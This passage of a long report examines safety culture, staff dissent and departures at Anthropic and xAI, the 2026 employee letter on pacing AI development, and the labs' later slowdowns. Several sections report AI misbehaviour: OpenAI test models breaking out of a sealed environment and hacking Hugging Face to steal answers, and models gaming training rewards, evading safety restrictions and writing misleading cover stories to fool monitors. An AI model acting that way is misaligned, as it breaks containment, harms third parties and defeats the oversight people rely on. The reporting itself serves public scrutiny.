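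He replied with his own list. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was very unpopular. It had strictly limited what its models will say about biology, delayed the release of its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and lost government contracts by resisting the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had hurt Anthropic a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. Axios noted that some may even have helped its business, because Claude's app reached first place in the American app store after the dispute with the Pentagon.

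The two sides give conflicting accounts of Anthropic's record on legislation. Amodei says he argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, while the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different bills or different clauses.

The quarrel affects hiring because Anthropic's first employees came from the community now denouncing it. If young safety researchers hear from their teachers and friends that joining Anthropic is wrong, fewer of them will apply, and more of the applicants will be people who have never had doubts about it. Outside critics may also come to depend on the company's money. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the listing has made a group of effective altruists enormously rich. If they give much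 of that wealth to AI safety organisations, those organisations may hesitate to criticise the company their donors work for.

### The charge of conformity

Some critics say Anthropic hires people who agree with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and keeps them in agreement after they join. A recruiter reportedly told one rejected applicant that the interview was like a test of willingness to join the "cult". According to Znews, outsiders who had held talks with Anthropic told the Washington Post that its staff often repeated Amodei's positions.

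An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon has also called Anthropic an organisation that "loves and worships Claude". Gazetteer SF's *The Anthropic cult discourse continues* sensibly did not treat this as neutral, since OpenAI gains if its competitor looks like a sect. The word "cult" is too vague to be useful anyway, because plenty of companies have slogans, in-jokes and an admired founder.

Zarkesh (2026) makes a more precise criticism in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in about August 2026. Zarkesh accepts that the company selects for altruism and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but argues that this altruism can itself weaken the commitment to safety. People who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and therefore to give up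 any safety principle that slows it down. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

According to the letter, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to think that pushing towards self-improving AI was desirable. This shift resembles the normalisation of deviance.

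Zarkesh adds that Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Anthropic justifies racing by saying that it can't trust its competitors to lead, and the more generously its staff think of OpenAI, the weaker that justification becomes. People who have built their identity around doing good find it especially painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh began to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world while still working there, but only recognised the extent of their own motivated reasoning after leaving.

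One former employee's letter can't establish how thousands of other people think, but it is persuasive because the writer also credits Anthropic for its research, its openness about risk and its recent sacrifices. The letter is also consistent with what others have said. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" (The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). That remark was too general to show which decisions Sharma meant.

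A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre, and that it is trying to show that a careful lab can succeed commercially. The company's prospectus describes a workplace where "the best argument wins, not the loudest voice or the most senior title" (Basu, in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic*). Some evidence supports this account. At a 2023 meeting that Vox observed, Kaplan warned Evan Hubinger not to assume that his hypothesis about deceptive models was true, and Hubinger explained what would make it hard to test. Vendrov also found that leaders could be receptive to criticism.

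Yet Vendrov's experience also shows how a culture of argument can fail. He suspected that the company was working on the wrong things, such as automating customer support to raise money, and that its approach to safety would not work for larger models. "I can't win any of the arguments," he recalled thinking. He resolved to find better evidence, then left. The engineers who wanted to delay the Challenger launch could not prove their case either. Letting the best argument win works well for technical questions that an experiment can settle. But when the question is whether to go ahead at all, it favours the side that doesn't have to prove its case, which at a frontier lab is usually the one that wants to continue.

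### How to find out whether screening narrows disagreement

Hubinger and other senior staff publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning, so Anthropic's screening hasn't made employees afraid to mention danger. But believing that AI is dangerous is part of the company's mission, so a harder test is whether employees disagree over whether Anthropic should be racing, and say so while they still work there.

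An anonymous poll on a particular decision would help explain a lack of open dissent. If 40% of staff privately opposed dropping the promise to halt training but only a handful objected on Slack, that would mean people hold a healthy range of opinions but don't feel able to express them. If only 2% opposed it privately, the more likely cause would be hiring, or the talks and daily conversations that follow. Asking new employees the same questions in their first week and again a year later would separate these two explanations, because screening affects what people believe when they arrive and the culture affects how those beliefs change.

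The loose scripting of the culture interview, which Millet criticised, could help show how screening for mission affects dissent. Some interviewers must be stricter than others, and if Anthropic assigns them according to who is free, chance will decide whether similar candidates get a strict or a lenient one. The company could then compare how often each group's recruits later reported a hazard, opposed a release or asked for more time. If the strict interviewers' recruits object more often, the screening is giving the company the critics it says it wants; if they object less often, it is filtering critics out.

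It would also have to record what happened to the objections, because a lab could have hundreds of arguments a year and never delay anything. The most useful figures would be how many releases or training runs Anthropic has changed because an employee below the top ranks objected, and how much each change cost.

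## xAI: hiring for speed and long hours

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023 and promised it would be the safer of the two companies, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Like Anthropic, xAI began with an ambitious purpose and a criticism of OpenAI. But it recruited for talent and stamina more than for caution, and outside experts now rate its safety practices far below Anthropic's.

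### Musk's argument for a truth-seeking AI

When Musk launched xAI, he argued that an AI driven by curiosity about the universe would rather study humanity than destroy it, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He also argues that training a model to give politically acceptable answers teaches it to lie, which is dangerous in a very capable system. His favourite example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after receiving orders to hide the purpose of their mission.

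The point about lying is serious, and safety researchers at other labs also worry about deceptive models. The point about curiosity is much weaker, because a biologist can find mice fascinating and still kill them in experiments. The argument also considers only the AI's own goals, but a perfectly truthful model could still give a murderer accurate instructions for making nerve gas.

Musk's theory affects how staff see safety work. If refusals and filters are a kind of dishonesty, an engineer who adds them is working against the mission. Hayden Field's article *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026) quotes a former employee who said that "safety means censorship, in a sense" to Musk.

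### How xAI hires and works

In its job advertisements, xAI has described a flat organisation in which everyone does hands-on work and leadership goes to people who show initiative and deliver. An engineer reads each applicant's statement of exceptional work they have done. The first interview lasts 15 minutes, and the company aims to finish the rest within a week. In one respect the statement is a better test than Anthropic's culture interview, because candidates can't rehearse a track record. But like promotion at a traditional technology company, it favours people who finish projects over people who stop bad ones.

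Musk rewards speed. Sulaiman Ghori, then an engineer at xAI, said on the podcast *Relentless* in January 2026 that Musk had promised a colleague a Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, for getting a training run going on new chips within 24 hours, and that the colleague won it.

The hours are very long. Vahid Kazemi, who worked on audio models, said he regularly worked 12-hour days, including weekends and holidays, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026). Calvin French-Owen kept similar hours at OpenAI, but only for one seven-week launch. Co-founder Greg Yang left xAI in January 2026 with Lyme disease. He thought he had caught it long before and noticed the symptoms only once he had weakened his immune system by pushing himself hard at xAI.

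xAI had few managers, so engineers could release changes to the public with little oversight. One of Field's sources said engineers immediately "push to prod", or release changes straight to users, and that for a long time no person reviewed those changes. In February 2025, for example, users found that Grok, xAI's supposedly truth-seeking chatbot, had hidden instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, blamed a recent recruit from OpenAI. He said the recruit had not yet absorbed xAI's culture and had made the change without asking. xAI reversed it. Whoever was at fault, a single employee had been able to change what Grok told users about the company's owner.

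Lower-paid staff had much less freedom. In September 2025 xAI told its data annotators, who label and correct material for training Grok, to complete a series of tests by the next morning. It then dismissed at least 500 of them. It cut off their access to company systems at once but paid them until their contracts ended or until 30 November (Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*). One test was for "shitposters and doomscrollers", and others covered safety tasks such as trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

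### An older style of management

Much of this approach predates xAI. Weeks after buying Twitter in 2022, Musk told its staff to commit to being "extremely hardcore" or leave with severance pay. The company lost roughly 80% of its workforce within months, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, including amputations and one death. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's belief that the company was on an urgent quest to give humanity a refuge in space. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains staff extensively in safety. If those employees were right, a mission to save humanity can make people careless about their coworkers' safety, even when the mission doesn't involve AI.

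The Next Web argues that Musk's style works in hardware engineering but does badly in research, where the best people have plenty of other offers and little patience for instability. A prototype rocket's explosion is also easier to notice than a chatbot's failures, which can occur in millions of private conversations. SpaceX keeps people out of the area before testing a prototype, whereas xAI was testing its changes on the public.

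### The founders leave

Musk started xAI with 11 co-founders, and all of them had reportedly left by 28 March 2026. AI Directory's *Most xAI original co-founders have left since 2023* (2026) reports that Kyle Kosic left in 2024, Christian Szegedy in February 2025 and Babuschkin in August 2025. The other eight left in the first three months of 2026. By contrast, Anthropic's seven founders still control their company together.

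The public farewells were friendly. Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, wrote on 9 February that it was "time for my next chapter" and that a small team using AI could now "move mountains". Jimmy Ba, who left the next day, thanked Musk and predicted that 2026 would be the most consequential year yet "for the future of our species". Ba reportedly left amid tension over demands to improve the models, but neither he nor Wu complained about safety. Babuschkin, by contrast, started an investment firm to support safety research.

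Musk told staff that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company" (Newsmax, *xAI Faces Key Exits, Musk Promises Moon Factories*, 2026). A month later he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026).

Money may explain some of the timing of the departures. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, which gave employees with shares more freedom to start something of their own. Kazemi did so, complaining that all AI labs were building "the exact same thing, and it's boring". Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left by May. At least 11 of them joined Meta and at least seven joined Thinking Machines, according to Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas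 del equipo que crea videos* (2026).

### Criticism from rival labs

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, days after an earlier version had praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Other leading labs usually publish a report on a new model's safety tests, called a system card or model card, but xAI had not. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a report. Marks conceded that the other labs' release practices had problems too.

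Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so outsiders could not judge them. It released a model card in August.

xAI's written safety policy was also late. In February 2025 the company published a draft that would apply only to "future systems not currently in development" and promised an update within three months (xAI, 2025). It missed the 10 May deadline (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*) and finished the policy on 20 August. On 31 December, the day before California's new AI safety law took effect, xAI issued another version written to comply with that law.

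The current version, dated 30 June 2026, is much fuller. In it, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and to assign named risks to particular owners. It calls scenarios in which people lose control of an AI "speculative", but says it tests for warning signs such as deception. xAI now also describes its AI as "built with rigorous safety and security at every stage of development".

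### The undressed photographs

xAI's handling of sexualised images shows how it worked in practice. Çelebi noted that, by May 2025, a report had revealed that Grok would remove the clothes from photographs of women if users asked. xAI nevertheless later launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual material. Around the new year, users created huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children.

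X first limited image generation to paying customers, then said in mid-January 2026 that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The fix came roughly eight months after the first warning, and Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) described it as coming "after some initial delays".

This was foreseeable without a theory of superintelligence, since established social media companies have long employed people to think about abusive images. A reviewer with the power to delay the launch could have insisted on the January restriction before release.

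SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations resulting from the delay, according to a Reuters report by Satter, Wang and Dastin. It had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, some of which could come from complaints about Grok's images (*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*).

### What former staff say

Two former employees spoke anonymously to Field in February 2026. One said "safety is a dead org at xAI", because the company had let the safety team go and kept little beyond basic filters for content such as child sexual abuse material. He said staff used a company-wide group chat that included Musk to make many decisions about what to release. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that "you survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

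"Zero" is an exaggeration, at least for 2025. Norman Mu, who led a safety team at xAI before leaving, credited the team with the company's first risk framework and model cards, and several rounds of safety training. But Field found no safety team on the organisation chart that Musk published in February.

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and soon became a manager, gives a different account of who was to blame. He sued in June 2026, alleging that xAI dismissed him the previous September, just before he was due to present to its leaders on safety. His lawyers say that Musk had told the company to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored these instructions and retaliated against him (*xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026)). xAI did not immediately comment on the allegations. By Observer's account, Ba led safety at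 xAI and also played a key part in developing Grok. If so, the person responsible for slowing a release was also under pressure to improve the model and release it.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gave xAI an F, down from a D, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh of nine companies. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". But xAI had not answered its questionnaire, and the institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. The panel also graded evidence gathered before xAI published its June framework.

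### SpaceX's AI division

xAI no longer exists as a separate company. Musk dissolved it into SpaceX in May 2026, according to DoNews' *xAI*, and the business is now a division called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk elects most of SpaceX's directors through his special class of shares, as SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its prospectus, explains. No independent board could therefore overrule him on a release.

In August SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). That month he renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (IBTimes UK, 2026). He warned the engineers that anyone who wasted chips could lose their job, and said revenue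 per chip mattered more than test scores. In November the division disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine.

SpaceX's best customer for computing power is Anthropic, which is due to pay about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX has capacity to sell partly because xAI reportedly used less than half of its Colossus data centre in 2025 (IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026)). xAI therefore had spare chips in the year it released Grok 4 without a safety report, so it can't blame the state of its safety work on the kind of chip shortage that Jan Leike's team faced at OpenAI.

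### Hiring, ownership or a late start

xAI's record is hard to blame on the people it recruited. Its founders came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and other labs were glad to hire its researchers when they left. It also employed people who cared about safety, including Kim, Mu and Babuschkin, but they left or lost their jobs. The company had less trouble finding such people than giving them authority and keeping them.

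xAI's late start explains more. Both of Field's sources described a company trying to catch up, and such a lab has little patience for anything that delays a release. But Anthropic also started years after OpenAI, and it got the highest grade in the index. Meta was far behind in 2025 and rose to fourth place as xAI fell. Some of what xAI left out would also have taken very little time to provide, since a company that has already tested its model can publish the results in a few days.

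Musk's preferences are the explanation that best fits the evidence. His companies worked this way before xAI existed, he had the authority to change its priorities, and he took part in the chat where staff decided what to release. Kim's lawsuit is the main evidence against this. But even if Musk did order proper testing, the sexualised images spread months after Kim was dismissed, while Ba was still in his post. If Musk could threaten to sack engineers for wasting chips, he could also have threatened to sack them for skipping safety tests.

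## The 2026 employee letter asking for ways to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, described xAI as the only conspicuous absence. Because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, it is unclear whether they were opposing their employers or supporting them.

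### What the signatories wanted

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) states that the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control the results, and society might need more time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on the tools, both technical and political, that would let people "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development.

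The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The employees addressed the government because a lab that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Even if two labs would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, each does better by carrying on, whether or not the other slows down. Both therefore keep going unless somebody can check that they are keeping to an agreement. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back their products risk breaking it, but a government can give them permission.

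The letter did not specify the tools for slowing AI development. A joint slowdown needs at least a way to measure a model's capability, a limit on that capability, and a way to catch anyone who secretly exceeds the limit. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause". Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

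### The events before the letter

Several disclosures in 2026 had alarmed people at the labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, it called for a mechanism to allow a coordinated worldwide pause in AI development, and said Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

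On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the most serious incident. It had been testing two models on hacking problems in a sealed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised its own test had caused it. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

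The letter appeared a week later. The hack probably persuaded many people to sign, but the idea was older. Anthropic had already called for global coordination in a June paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who both signed the letter. Most of the signatories who left comments wrote about the speed of progress rather than the hack. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of his team's work every month and that he didn't know where this would stop.

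### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The last column of the table below uses company statements reported by Mowshowitz and by Gold (*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of the total | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Supported the letter |
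| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Supported its aim |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Did not immediately reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Declined to comment |
| Others | 18 | 2% | |

The letter had 1,171 signatories when the site was updated soon afterwards, and 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August, and a later copy of the site shows 1,386, including Ilya Sutskever.

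Job titles give little information about what the signatories do, because OpenAI and Anthropic call many employees "member of technical staff" and hundreds of people gave no title. But the list clearly includes many people besides safety researchers, such as recruiters, salespeople, a lawyer and people who train the models.

Of the first 1,134 signatories, 867 gave their names. In 2024, only one named signatory of the Right to Warn letter still worked at a lab. Several signatories of the 2026 letter later resigned, including Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, and Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind. The other 267 stayed anonymous, though many worked for companies that supported the letter. They may have worried about their employers or not wanted strangers to find their names.

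An estimate attributed to Jasmine Wang, who signed the letter while working at OpenAI, is that 8–10% of frontier lab staff signed it. With 1,386 signatures, that implies about 14,000 to 17,000 employees. Andrew Trask calculated a much lower overall share on the first evening, using LinkedIn's employee counts. Trask's figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced, were about 4% for three labs together, with 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

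LinkedIn's counts are probably too high. LinkedIn listed 10,473 employees for OpenAI, well above the 8,000 the company planned to have by the end of the year. Judging by the companies' own figures, Anthropic had about 5,000 employees in July 2026 and OpenAI about 6,000. DeepMind's headcount is harder to estimate. It had roughly 4,000 staff in 2024, and if its whole staff grew as fast as its researchers and engineers did, it had between 6,000 and 7,000 by July 2026.

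Together, the three labs employ about 17,500 people. If all 1,386 signatories worked at these labs, they would make up just under 8% of the staff. But some worked at Meta or smaller companies, and some of Google's signatories worked outside DeepMind. A full count of frontier lab staff would also include AI employees at Meta and xAI, few of whom signed. Wang's estimate therefore looks a little high, and the true share is probably between 4% and 8%.

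Even at Anthropic, only about one in ten employees had signed by the end of the first day, whereas 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman. The Anthropic employees who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and others may not have seen the letter or thought their signature would matter.

### Whether signing was dissent

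Most of the signatories were not dissenting in the usual sense of wanting something their managers didn't want to give them. They made no demands of any company, and Anthropic's leaders had publicly asked for much the same thing in June. The day after the letter was published, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

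The letter's wording allowed people with very different views to sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think progress was dangerously fast yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

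Some signatories used their comments to criticise their employers' work. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Both wrote under their own names while still employed, which is good evidence that staff at these companies can voice serious doubts. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left comments, and few of those comments were so critical.

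The letter could be useful, even if it wasn't a protest, by showing employees at different labs that they agreed. An engineer at OpenAI might privately favour slowing down but assume that an engineer at Google would never support it. If both sign a public letter, each learns what the other thinks and knows that the other knows. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave this "common knowledge" as a reason for signing. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

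### A letter that asked employers for something

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the kind of pressure the Pentagon had put on Anthropic (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Employers were less willing to grant this request than the later one for ways to slow AI development.

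The signatories were defending a competitor's decision, even though their own employers stood to win the work that Anthropic had lost. Their effort failed, and within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement gave the military broad discretion. Google made its own deal in April.

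The two letters of 2026 had roughly the same number of signatures at first, but OpenAI supported the one that asked the government to prepare for a slowdown and acted against the one that asked the company to refuse a customer. The size of a petition is therefore a poor guide to how much power staff have. Google's staff had more success in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract the company could give up at little cost.

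### What employees told Axios in November

On 24 November, Mills (2026) gave a much more pessimistic account of opinion inside the labs in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult, or even impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

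The sources described two technical problems. The first arises in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many approaches to a task and gets a reward for passing a test. More capable models find more ways to pass without doing what the researchers wanted, including by getting around safety restrictions. The second is that monitors check the reasoning models write down before they act for signs of bad intentions, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". Each problem makes the other worse, because a model can learn to cheat a monitor just as it learns to cheat other tests.

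Axios did not say what share of employees held these views. Its two dozen sources were a large number for a news story but a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, senior researchers such as Evan Hubinger had already said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and both companies had reported that their models had broken out of tests.

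Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Others feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They said this anonymously, whereas hundreds of people put their names to the July letter, which their leaders supported. Confidentiality explains part of this difference, since the sources were describing unreleased models. But the difference also suggests that lab employees find it easier to warn the public about AI than to criticise the people who run their company.

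OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, and awkward for both Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the models that hacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell but that its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). If labs stop releasing their best models but keep using them to build better ones, customers lose access and outsiders have less chance to find problems, while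 the most dangerous work continues. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in July that rules covering only public models could slow access "without slowing the frontier".

### What the companies did

OpenAI acted first. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI also shut down the prototype involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. In August it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said the same month that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the two companies seemed to have swapped roles.

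The delay to Astra was short. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly, but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Four days earlier, the company had begun training a significantly more powerful model.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026), he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for limits shared by all labs, which they would exceed only if they understood their models' behaviour well enough.

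On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei still opposed a general pause, but he wanted governments to be able to block risky training, and labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

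In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, modelled the effect of the six-week training delay. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The effect could be this small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the run can start with better methods, and because its competitors do not have to wait. The delay would give the rest of the world little extra time, but it may still do some good if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix security problems.

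### How much staff pressure mattered

The effect of staff pressure is hard to separate from what leaders already wanted, but the order of events rules out some explanations. Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism nearly two months before the letter, so the signatories did not give its leaders the idea. OpenAI paused training because of the hack. Anthropic told Axios about its own training delay for the Axios report, so the report can't have caused the delay. Amodei also said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

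Individual researchers' worries could have mattered more than the letter. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how labs thought about building larger models safely, and that there was "a lot of real concern" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Lab leaders depend on these researchers to tell them what the models are doing, and would struggle to replace them. Coxon's resignation may also have affected the timing of Amodei's September essay, which appeared four days later, although Amodei could have been working on it for weeks.

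The letter probably helped leaders ask for a slowdown they already wanted. A chief executive who asks for one can look weak to investors and self-serving to politicians. The request is easier to make with support from a thousand employees, including some at rival companies.

The best evidence of staff pressure would be a step that leaders had resisted and then took because staff demanded it. OpenAI took such a step in May 2024, when it dropped its lifelong ban on criticism by former staff after an outcry, and Google stopped enforcing a similar ban at DeepMind in October 2026. None of the steps OpenAI and Anthropic took to slow down clearly fits that description.

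### Whether the warnings are advertising

Sceptics doubt the warnings because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also boasting that the model is extremely powerful. In June The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* discussed the companies' warnings alongside their plans to go public. The November Axios report could also serve as advertising, since it mentioned that a mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years.

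Sceptics also suspect that the labs want regulation to keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's "safetyist" allies of wanting the government to control every model and chip. Some signatories shared part of this worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed letting companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

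Coxon had answered the charge when he resigned in September, writing that "this is not a marketing stunt" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). He said many executives sounded calmer in the press than they did in private. Anonymous accusations from employees that their bosses put profits first are also bad publicity. On the morning Axios published its report, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The report may not have caused the fall, but there was no sign that it appealed to investors.

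The sceptics have a better case against the companies than against their employees. Supporting the letter cost OpenAI and Anthropic almost nothing and made them look responsible. OpenAI's disclosure of the hack is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and gone to the police. Delaying a training run is more convincing because it costs money.

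A warning can also be both sincere and profitable, so the details of any regulation matter more than the companies' motives. A limit on how capable models can be would restrict the leading labs first, whereas an expensive licensing process would hurt their smaller competitors most.

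## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the rules on speaking up

About two months after the July letter, OpenAI dismissed one of its signatories, Jasmine Wang, and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs and that the reasons they were given don't make sense.

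### What the three worked on

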